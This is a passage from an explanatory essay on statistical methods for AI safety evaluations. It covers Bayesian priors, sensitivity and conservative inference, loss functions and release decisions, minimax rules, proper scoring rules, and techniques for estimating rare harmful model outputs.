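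A Bayesian can reply that two harmful answers in 628 trials are the same evidence whether or not the company looked earlier. If the prior is right, stopping early does not distort the posterior. Suppose a tester stops testing each model when the posterior probability that its rate exceeds 1% is 5%. About 5% of those models will have a rate above 1%, under any stopping rule that depends only on the results. This 5% applies to the whole mixture of models that the prior assumes, while the 9.3% applies only to models with a rate of exactly 1%.

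The reply is only as reliable as the prior, and it fails if the company stopped because of something it knew about the model but did not report.

 An outside reader usually cannot check either condition, so a company should publish its stopping plan even if its own analysts are Bayesians.

The freedom to continue testing is useful when evaluators have access for only a short time. Hariri and colleagues recommend watching the width of the credible intervals during the test and adding trials only where an interval is still too wide.

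### What priors and pooling changed in practice

A Bayesian analysis sometimes changes the stated uncertainty without changing the ranking of models. Hariri and colleagues compared eleven language models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate on a problem is (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). The average of these estimates over all problems always ranks the models in the same order as plain accuracy.

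One comparison measured how many attempts per problem each method needed before its ranking of the models matched the final ranking and stayed there. On two of the contests, the Bayesian estimate needed 44.2 and 27.1 attempts on average, while the best version of pass@k needed 69.5 and 48.5. However, the final ranking was the Bayesian method's own ranking after 80 attempts, which favours that method. The gain also cannot come from the prior, because plain accuracy would have done equally well. The comparison mainly shows that pass@k is a noisy way to rank models by their accuracy.

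Hariri and colleagues also simulated updated versions of eight models and used results from the old versions as a prior. This improved the rankings when there were few new attempts. But when they gave the old results too much weight, the rankings became worse, as new attempts accumulated, than those from a uniform prior.

The prior matters much more when the question goes beyond the data. An independent Bayesian re-analysis of METR's results on its enlarged task suite modeled each AI's ability as depending on its release date, and each task's difficulty as depending on how long the task takes people, plus a random term for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length. The author tried modeling the growth of ability with a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off.

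All four curves fitted the data about equally well. The average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual successes and failures was 0.067 for each, and they scored almost the same on a measure of how well they predict left-out data. But their forecasts differ greatly. On the curve that levels off, the 50% horizon almost never reaches one month, while on the other three it does sooner or later. Adding METR's older data did not settle which curve is right. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how probable one considers each curve before seeing the data, and no evaluation of a current model can do much to change that.

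Even for models METR had already tested, the estimates depended heavily on the structure of the statistical model. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 15 minutes. With a straight line for growth, the re-analysis gave 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes when it averaged over easy and hard tasks of the same length. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model that also averages over such tasks, and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from the re-analysis because it treated rough guesses of task length like measured times, so errors in the guesses looked like variation in difficulty. Checking only the priors of the two Bayesian models would have missed this problem.

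*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation that would be very hard to repeat. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a language model.

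The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

Nine successes are too few to support a strong conclusion, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. The model assumes that effects are similar across tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. The group with language models had done better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). For the three core tasks together, the model estimated the ratio at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of the same kind,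 the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that language models help.

The figure 0.79 concerns completing three tasks and 1.42 concerns a typical single task, so they estimate different quantities. But 0.79 and 1.32 refer to the same outcome, and the estimate changed direction because of the results on the other tasks. The priors were weak, so this change came mostly from the assumption that the tasks are similar. That assumption is plausible for laboratory skills, though participants could choose which tasks to attempt, and they could not try to produce virus until they had grown cells. Hong and colleagues chose the model after seeing the results, by comparing how well four candidates predicted left-out data. All four gave similar pooled estimates.

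### Who chooses the prior

The main objection to Bayesian estimates is that the prior can decide the answer, and the person who chooses it may want a particular answer. Suppose a developer argues that its earlier models were extremely safe and uses a prior with a = 1 and b = 9,999. The 95% upper bound is 0.030% before the test and 0.029% after 300 trials without a harmful answer. The test barely changes the bound, but the developer can still present it as the result of an evaluation. Hariri and colleagues list cherry-picked priors among the possible misuses of their own method.

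Honest experts can also be badly wrong. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants without language models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. If the true rate had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. A prior concentrated around these forecasts would have pulled the estimates far from the observed rates.

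One safeguard is a sensitivity analysis, in which the tester repeats the calculation with several priors and reports all the results. In the 300-trial example, all four priors in the table give a 95% upper bound below 1%, so the choice between them hardly matters for a developer with a limit of 1%. With a limit of 0.5%, only two of the four give a bound that meets it, and an honest report would have to say so. The analysis works only if it includes priors that a sceptic would choose, because the developer's very optimistic prior makes the system appear to meet any plausible limit.

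A tester can also fix the prior before she sees the data, preferably in a public register. This prevents her from adjusting it to get a result she likes, though she can still start with an optimistic one. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues registered the analysis of the primary outcome before they learned who had been in which group, but they did not register the Bayesian model. The safeguard therefore covers the primary estimate of 0.79 but not the Bayesian estimate of 1.42. The METR re-analysis used priors that AI coding assistants chose and its author judged reasonable enough. Nobody with an interest in the result chose these priors, but no particular evidence supports them either.

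Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, have a stricter method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it further. The assessor states only the few probabilities she can justify with evidence, rather than a complete prior. She then considers all priors that agree with these statements and reports the least favourable result (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*).

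Suppose an evaluator can justify a 90% probability that a model's harm rate is at most 0.1%, and nothing more about the rate. She wants to know the probability that the model's next 300 answers will all be harmless. Before any test, the worst prior that fits her statement puts 90% on a rate of exactly 0.1% and 10% on a rate of 100%. Under that prior, the probability is 0.9 × 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 67%.

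After 300 harmless answers, a rate of 100% is impossible, so the worst prior is a different one. If it puts the remaining 10% on some rate r, the probability of 300 more harmless answers is

[0.9 · 0.999⁶⁰⁰ + 0.1 · (1 − r)⁶⁰⁰] / [0.9 · 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.1 · (1 − r)³⁰⁰].

This probability is lowest at r = 0.34%. At that rate, the first 300 trials would produce no failures about a third of the time, but the next 300 would probably produce at least one. The clean test has therefore raised the guaranteed probability by 5 points, to 72%.

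The result is conservative only among priors consistent with what the assessor stated. The uniform prior, which contradicts her statement, gives 50%. The worst prior also depends on the question. If she asks instead whether the rate is at most 1%, the worst prior places her 10% doubt on rates just above 1%, and the probability that the rate is within the limit is at least 99.3%.

Caution of this kind can require many more trials. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many times software must work without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will work the next 46 times. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then considered every prior that gives three ranges of failure rates the same probabilities as the uniform prior does, and took the worst case. In one version, the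 number rose to 46,861. An assessor who uses the uniform prior but cannot justify its details would therefore run only about a tenth of the trials that this worst case requires.

If the assessor has made only one statement like the one above, a single harmful answer in the test reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, however many harmless answers there were. To avoid this, she has to divide the possible rates into at least three ranges and justify a probability for each. The calculations assume independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

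An interested party can still overstate the one probability the method requires. If the developer claims to be 90% sure that the harm rate is at most 0.01%, rather than at most 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of 300 more harmless answers rises from 72% to 94%. But the claim is now a single statement about the harm rate, and a regulator can ask what evidence supports it.

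## Choosing an estimate by the cost of being wrong

People who agree on a posterior can still disagree about which number to report from it. With a uniform prior and no harmful answers in 300 trials, the posterior mean is 0.33% and the 95% upper bound is 0.99%. Which is the better estimate depends on the consequences of estimating too low or too high.

*Statistical decision theory* puts these consequences into the calculation. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave the theory its general form. A decision problem has *states* (here the possible values of θ), *actions* (such as reporting a certain number or releasing the model) and a *loss function* L(θ, d), which states how costly action d is when θ is the true value. A rule δ picks an action for every possible data set, and its *risk* is

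R(θ, δ) = E_θ[L(θ, δ(X))],

the average loss over imagined repetitions. Mean squared error is the risk for the loss (d − θ)². Wald also counted the cost of the observations as part of the risk.

The risk depends on θ, so usually no single rule has the lowest risk for every θ. A tester with a prior can average the risk over it. L. J. Savage argued in 1954, from axioms about consistent choice, that a rational person acts as if she had both a prior and a scale of how good each outcome is. After the test, the tester can instead keep her one data set fixed and average the loss over the posterior. The University of British Columbia's *Decision Theory Starting Points* calls this average the posterior risk. The University of Bath's *Statistical Decision Theory* proves that picking the action with the lowest posterior risk for each data set gives the rule with the lowest average risk over the prior.

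### Which estimate each loss selects

Squared error selects the posterior mean. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, shows this without calculus. Write m for the posterior mean. Splitting the error d − θ into (d − m) + (m − θ), much as in the split into variance and bias, gives

E[(d − θ)² | x] = (d − m)² + Var(θ | x).

The tester's choice of d affects only the first term, and that term is zero when d = m.

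Now suppose that each percentage point of underestimation costs α and each point of overestimation costs β. If the tester raises her estimate by a tiny amount ε, she saves αε if θ lies above it and loses βε if θ lies below it. Raising the estimate pays as long as α·P(θ > d) is larger than β·P(θ < d), so she should stop where

P(θ < d) = α/(α + β).

The estimate with the lowest expected cost is the posterior median if underestimating and overestimating cost the same per unit of error, and the 90% quantile if underestimating costs 9 times as much. In the 300-trial example with a uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ is below d is 1 − (1 − d)³⁰¹. Setting this to 0.9 gives d = 1 − 0.1^(1/301), or 0.76%.

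Ohio State University's *Loss functions* (2017) notes that if the loss function treats every miss as equally bad, however small, the best estimate is the posterior's highest point. In this example, that point is at zero, which is also the unbiased estimate.

| Loss | Selected summary | Estimate for 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Mode | 0% |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.23% |
| Squared error | Mean | 0.33% |
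| Underestimation costs 9 times as much | 90% quantile | 0.76% |
| Underestimation costs 20 times as much | 95.2% quantile | 1.01% |

A tester who reports 0.76% and one who reports 0.23% have the same posterior, so they are equally suspicious of the model. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how bad each kind of error would be.

With linear costs, the tenth point of underestimation is no worse than the first. *LINEX* loss, short for linear-exponential, makes the cost grow exponentially on the dangerous side and roughly linearly on the other:

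L(θ, d) = exp(a(θ − d)) − a(θ − d) − 1, with a > 0.

Under LINEX loss, the best estimate of the harm rate θ given the evaluation result x is d = (1/a)·ln E[exp(aθ) | x]. If a is 200, the loss from underestimating the harm rate by one percentage point is about four times the loss from overestimating it by one point. For errors of two points, it is 16 times as large. With this value of a, the estimate for a result of 0 harmful outcomes in 300 trials is 0.54%.

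The same reasoning applies to time horizons. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval extending to 20 hours 25 minutes. Suppose a developer treats this interval as a posterior, though METR does not offer it as one, with the estimate as the median and the upper half following a normal curve in log time. If underestimating the horizon is nine times as bad for her as overestimating it by the same amount, she should plan for the 90th percentile, which is about 12 hours. This holds whether she measures her errors in hours or in doublings, because the same horizon is the 90th percentile on both scales. The estimate that minimizes squared error would depend on the scale.

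### A release decision

Wald's first example is an inspector who accepts or rejects a batch of manufactured goods after checking a sample of it. A developer with a new model is in much the same position. Suppose she wants to release it only if its harm rate is at most 1%. Wrongly clearing a model costs 20 units, wrongly holding one back costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the posterior probability that θ exceeds 1%, clearing has an expected cost of 20p and holding has an expected cost of 1 − p. She should hold the model when

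20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or 4.76%.

With a uniform prior and no harmful answers in 300 trials, p is 0.99³⁰¹, or 4.86%. So she should hold the model, although it never answered harmfully and the posterior mean is only a third of her limit. The 95% upper bound is also below the limit, but given her costs she should use the 95.2% quantile, which is just above the limit. Two more harmless answers would reverse the decision.

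The prior also affects the probability that θ exceeds a limit. The table gives this probability for limits of 1% and 0.5% under the same four priors.

| Prior | θ above 1% | θ above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.9% | 22% |
| Jeffreys | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Earlier models | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Flat in log θ | 0.2% | 1.3% |

With a limit of 1%, only the uniform prior leads her to hold the model. With a limit of 0.5%, Jeffreys' prior does too.

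A developer might compare the point estimate directly with the limit. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls this *as-if optimization*, because it is the best decision only if the estimate is exactly right. He recommends judging such a rule by how it performs in every state the decision-maker considers possible. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is below 1% whenever the test finds at most two harmful answers. A developer who clears the model in all these cases will clear a model with a true rate of 1.2% about 30% of the time. If she requires a test with no harmful answers, she will clear it only 2.7% of the time, but she will also hold back 78% of models with a true rate of 0.5%, compared with 19% under the as-if rule.

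A point estimate also doesn't show how much data it is based on. After 9 harmful answers in 3,000 trials, the posterior mean is again 0.33%, but the probability that θ exceeds 1% is less than 1 in 100,000. If wrongly clearing a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding it, the developer should clear this model and hold the one that gave no harmful answers in 300 trials.

These results assume that all wrong clearances are equally bad. In one version of Wald's example, a wrong decision is worse the further the true rate is from the limit. If each point above the limit is 20 times as bad as each point below it, the developer should clear the model after 300 harmless answers. If θ exceeds 1%, the expected excess is 0.33 points, whereas if θ is below 1%, it is on average 0.72 points below. She should hold the model only if the ratio is above 43 to 1. With a ratio of 1 to 1, she could compare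 the posterior mean with the limit after all, because the difference between the expected losses from clearing and holding is then proportional to the mean minus the limit.

With fixed costs of 20 and 1 and a uniform prior, the developer could have known before the test that 300 trials were too few to change her decision, because even the best possible result would leave p above 1/21. To see this, she would have had to consider results she had not observed. According to Manski, the Bayesian statistician James Berger found it "rather bizarre" to minimise an average over possible data sets when one of them is already known. Manski replies that someone still choosing how to collect data has no data to condition on yet. Because access windows are short, planning the test may matter as much as analysing the results afterwards.

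### Guarding against the worst true value

Wald thought that in many problems the experimenter has no known prior. For these he studied *minimax* rules, which minimize the highest risk over all possible θ.

Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives the minimax estimate of a proportion under squared error. He looks for a Bayes estimator whose risk is the same for every θ. Such an estimator must be minimax. If another rule had a lower maximum, it would have a lower risk at every θ and so a lower average under the prior, which is impossible because the Bayes estimator already has the lowest average. With a beta prior that has a = b, the mean squared error is

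[a² + (n − 4a²)·θ(1 − θ)] / (n + 2a)².

This no longer depends on θ if 4a² = n, so a = √n/2 and the estimator is

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n).

For 300 trials, this means adding about 8.7 harmful and 8.7 harmless answers. If the real data contain no harmful answers, the estimate is 8.7/317.3, or 2.7%.

The number is so high because rates near 50% are the hardest to estimate. At a true rate of 50%, the typical error of X/300 is 2.89 percentage points. The minimax estimator has a typical error of 2.73 points at every true rate. This is 15 times the typical error of X/300 when the true rate is 0.1%, and the minimax estimator is more accurate than X/300 only for true rates between 34% and 66%. Its prior, which Wald called least favourable, puts about 95% of the probability between 27% and 73%.

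The estimator pulls toward 50% from both sides, so the 2.7% does not reflect caution about harm. If all 300 answers were harmful, it would give 97.3%, which is too low for a model that always answers harmfully. The estimate is also very sensitive to the choice of loss. Hoff notes that dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ), which gives more weight to errors at extreme rates, makes X/n the minimax estimator. The estimate for 0 of 300 then falls from 2.7% to zero.

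The method also doesn't really avoid priors. Wald proved that when there are finitely many states and possible results, every admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior. A tester who reports 2.7% gets the same number as a colleague who, before the test, expected the model to answer about half of all prompts harmfully.

Manski recounts that Savage called minimax "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore their data completely. For example, suppose releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 1, releasing an unsafe one does damage of 20, and holding a model always gives an outcome of zero. Even an unsafe model occasionally passes a test, so any rule that sometimes releases a model has a negative expected outcome for some θ above the limit. A developer who considers only the worst case will therefore never release a model, even after a million harmless answers.

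*Minimax regret* avoids this. The regret of an action is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same state. As in the release decision above, holding a safe model has a regret of 1 and releasing an unsafe one has a regret of 20. A developer who always holds the model has a maximum expected regret of 1. If she releases it only when all 300 test answers are harmless, the maximum falls only to 0.98, because the worst case is a model almost exactly at the limit, which no test can reliably classify. Wald also considered losses with a middle range in which neither decision counts as wrong. If that range runs from 0.1% to 1.5%, the maximum expected regret of this rule falls to 0.26.

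In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff raised an objection that he considered very serious: an option that nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose a company can hold a model back, release it to a few customers or release it to everyone, with these outcomes:

| Option | Outcome if safe | Outcome if unsafe | Maximum regret, first two options only | Maximum regret, all three options |
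|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Limited release | 4 | −5 | 5 | 6 |
| Full release | 10 | −20 | – | 20 |

Adding full release to the options changes the minimax-regret choice from holding to a limited release. Manski accepts this because he thinks such an inconsistency matters only if it leads to worse outcomes. When a single option minimizes maximum regret, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. But the company usually chooses the options in a release decision, so it could get its limited release approved by also proposing a reckless full release that it never intended to carry out.

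### Scoring stated probabilities

Nobody can calculate the loss from an estimate of θ, because its true value remains unknown. A forecast that a released model will cause a serious incident within a year is easier to assess, because the outcome is known after a year. A *scoring rule* can then assign a penalty to the stated probability, even though the event happens at most once.

The rule should not tempt forecasters to misreport. If the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), someone who believes the probability is 10% gets the lowest expected penalty by saying 0%. A *proper* scoring rule gives the best expected score to people who state their actual probability. The *Brier score* does this by squaring the distance. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected penalty is

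q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. The *logarithmic score* is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Its expected value is also lowest at p = q.

| Stated probability | Brier, no incident | Brier, incident | Logarithmic, no incident | Logarithmic, incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
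| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.3 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but they differ a lot for rare events. If a forecaster believes the probability is 1% but reports 0%, her expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0001, while her logarithmic penalty is infinite if the event happens. This is a good argument against using the unbiased estimate as a forecast. A tester who sees no harmful answers in 300 trials has an unbiased estimate of zero, and if he forecasts that and the next answer is harmful, his logarithmic penalty is infinite. With the uniform prior's estimate of 1/302, it would be 5.7.

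### What a forecaster's record can show

A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event can happen even when 10% was the right forecast. Over many different events, people can check whether about a tenth of those she gave a 10% chance happened. They can also compare her average score with the scores of others who answered the same questions. Neyman's argument about a thousand different problems applies here too, with the advantage that people eventually learn the answers.

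For very rare events, even a long forecasting record is weak evidence of accuracy. If someone gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.1% and none occurs, her record looks perfect, but there would have been a 37% chance of the same result if the true probability had been 1% each time.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. We may have to wait decades to score these forecasts, but benchmark results arrive much sooner. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

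It is useful to know that experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks might suggest. Faster progress than expected raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so twenty forecasts that were all too low may reflect a single mistake. A correction learned from one kind of question may also fail on another. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, the forecast for participants with language models was already far too high, so raising it because experts underestimate progress on benchmarks would have made it worse.

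### Who should choose the loss

Wald treated the loss function as given, while Manski treats it as the decision-maker's choice. In an evaluation, the tester and the decision-maker are usually different people, and there are reasons to let the tester choose the loss function. Decision-makers often want one number. If they get a full posterior, they may read off the mean and adopt squared-error loss without noticing. According to Ohio State University, a loss function always exists even when people don't acknowledge it. An outside tester may also distrust the developer, who profits from a release while other people bear much of the harm, and may see a cautious estimate as the only protection she can offer those people.

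A reader can't tell from an estimate alone whether it was raised out of caution. Suppose a tester reports 0.76% because she thinks underestimation is nine times as bad as overestimation, but does not explain this. A developer who takes the number for a posterior mean, and assumes a posterior of the same general shape, will calculate a 27% probability that θ exceeds 1%, while the tester's posterior gives 4.9%. When the developer then applies her own 20-to-1 weighting, she counts the danger of underestimation twice. The developer may also discover that the tester's estimates tend to be too high and start to discount all of them, including those that contain no extra caution.

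Testers can also choose a loss function that doesn't fit the client's problem. Rougier gives the example of Netflix, which held a contest to predict how customers would rate films and scored the entries by squared error. In his view, the company mainly loses when it recommends a film the customer dislikes, so an error about a film it would never recommend hardly matters. Squared error is a reasonable default when nobody knows how much harm each error would do and errors in either direction are about equally bad, but those conditions don't both hold when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

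On balance, the decision-maker should choose the loss, but she can apply it only if the tester gives her enough information. She can't work out the probability that θ exceeds 1% from a posterior mean of 0.33% alone, so she can't tell whether her chosen loss requires her to hold the model. She needs the whole posterior, or the data and prior to calculate it. A tester who also wants to recommend a cautious figure can state it separately, along with the ratio of losses used to derive it.

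Publishing the posterior also lets people with different interests apply their own losses. A regulator who counts harm to the public might consider wrongly clearing a model 200 times as bad as wrongly holding it. The regulator would then hold the model whenever the probability that it exceeds the limit is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. With a uniform prior and a limit of 1%, the regulator would need 527 harmless answers in a row to clear the model, compared with 302 for the developer.

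Some people will refuse to put deaths and lost revenue on one scale. Wald thought it might be desirable to put a fixed limit on the probability of the worse error when one error can lead to deaths and the other can only lose money. A developer who clears a model only if all 300 of its test answers are harmless has at most a 4.9% chance of clearing it if its true rate of harmful answers is 1% or more. She can make that claim without a prior or a price for a human life, but someone still has to decide whether 4.9% is low enough.

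## Estimating harms too rare to appear in the test

A limit of 1% is far too high for some harms. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer to 1 prompt in 100,000. A test of 300 prompts has a 99.7% chance of missing this, but in a million uses the model would give about ten such answers. The chance that it would give none is below 1 in 20,000.

The earlier estimates are of little use for predicting harm over a million uses. With no harmful answers in 300 trials, the one-sided upper bound of 0.99% allows up to 9,900 harmful answers in that many uses, and the posterior means under the four priors correspond to between 440 and 3,300. A tester who wanted an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000 harmless answers in a row. To estimate such rare harms from a small test, she needs information beyond the count of harmful answers, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its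 possible answers, and usually an extra assumption.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given prompt gets a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for every prompt in a test and use the highest values to forecast the maximum across the much larger set of prompts that a deployed model receives.

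If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

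Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter each time prompts become ten times rarer, one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 2.1%, and one in a million has a probability above 5.4%. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the value for one prompt in 1,000 were 1 in 2,000 instead, the forecast for one in a million would fall from 5.4% to 1.4%.

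The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They also have to assume that the ten highest scores already lie where the line is straight, and that deployed models receive prompts from the same distribution as the test. They did not study changes in that distribution.

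The researchers tested the method by using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the highest elicitation probability in the larger set to within a factor of ten in 72% of the misuse forecasts, and in 86% of those that went from 900 prompts to 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

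The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues call both methods biased because an unbiased method, or strictly a median-unbiased one, would be too low half the time. For a developer worried about harm, a bias toward high forecasts is better than a bias toward low ones.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word). The probability of any harmful answer is what matters in practice, and measuring it requires sampling each prompt many times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with one model, and their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average.

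The tester in the 300-trial example could not use this method with the data she has. She sent each prompt once, so she knows only that every answer was harmless, and fitting a line requires ten measured probabilities. To measure them, she would have to use her limited requests to send the same prompts repeatedly. The experiments by Jones and colleagues covered at most three powers of ten in the number of prompts, so going from 300 prompts to a million would take her slightly beyond what they checked.

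### Reweighting answers from another model

Extrapolation needs the elicitation probabilities of individual prompts, which can themselves be too small to measure by plain sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate them by *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a second model that gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the difference. If P(x) is the probability of answer x under the model being tested and Q(x) is its probability under the second model, the estimate from k answers is

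(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ)·P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The estimate is unbiased. A harmful answer x comes up with probability Q(x) and counts for P(x)/Q(x), so on average it contributes P(x), as it should.

Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would see no harmful answer 95% of the time. Now suppose the tester instead draws the 500 samples from a second model that answers harmfully half the time, and that each harmful answer is 5,000 times as probable under this model. About 250 of the samples will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The typical error in the estimated probability is about 4.5% of the true value.

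Real gains are smaller because the ratios P/Q vary from answer to answer. Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 prompts, comparing 1,000 reweighted samples per prompt with 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched the larger samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They left out prompts whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by ordinary sampling.

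The estimate also assumes that the second model gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the tested model. Suppose the tested model gives two kinds, each with probability 1 in 20,000, and the second model gives one kind half the time but the other only once in 100,000 answers. With 500 samples from the second model, there is a 99.5% chance that the estimate will be about 1 in 20,000, which is half the true total. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, it will be about 1%, which is 100 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased because these values average out to the true total, but the tester will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error in the samples.

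Importance sampling also requires a reliable judge of harm and the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have. Each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the prompts without changing their meaning, the estimates often changed by several powers of ten, so a developer needs estimates for many prompts before forecasting anything about deployment.

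### Dividing a rare event into stages

*Sequential Monte Carlo* needs only a model's answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it for behaviours that come in degrees, such as overly long answers. The method sends the model a batch of random prompts, keeps, say, the 10% with the longest answers, and generates variations of those prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest one kept. It repeats this with each new batch until many answers exceed the length of interest. If this takes three rounds of selection and 40% of the final batch exceeds that length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500.

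The method worked with as few as 200 answers per estimate, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probabilities hold only for artificial prompts generated by a mathematical rule, because the method needs a distribution it can move through in small steps. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. A harm that is either present or absent has no intermediate stages for the method to use, unless the tester can find a graded measure that leads up to it.

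### Lower bounds with a proof

All these methods give estimates that could be badly wrong. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a provable lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. This sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because it leaves out any harmful answers the search missed. Further searching can only raise the bound. Unlike a 95% confidence bound, it has no 5% chance of being wrong, and a poor search makes it less useful but still correct.

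They compared the method with Clopper-Pearson intervals from ordinary sampling, giving each a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit was always zero because no sampled answer was harmful. The method's proven lower bounds were above zero in nearly every case, but the highest was only 1.34 in a million. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the same prompt was 10%, so the two methods together leave a range of almost five powers of ten. The comparison also puts ordinary sampling at a disadvantage because, judging by the upper limits, 1,000 tokens produced only about 11 to 95 answers.

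A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe. With a lower bound of 1.34 in a million, a million uses of that exact prompt with the same settings would produce at least 1.3 harmful answers on average. A bound of zero might mean only that the search failed. The proof also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. In three of the four experiments, the judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained any word from a short list.

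### When an unbiased estimator returns zero

Testing which methods are accurate for very rare events requires knowing the true probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a case where these can be measured. They feed random strings of tokens to a very small language model that always outputs its most probable next token, and ask how often it outputs one particular token. They measured the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

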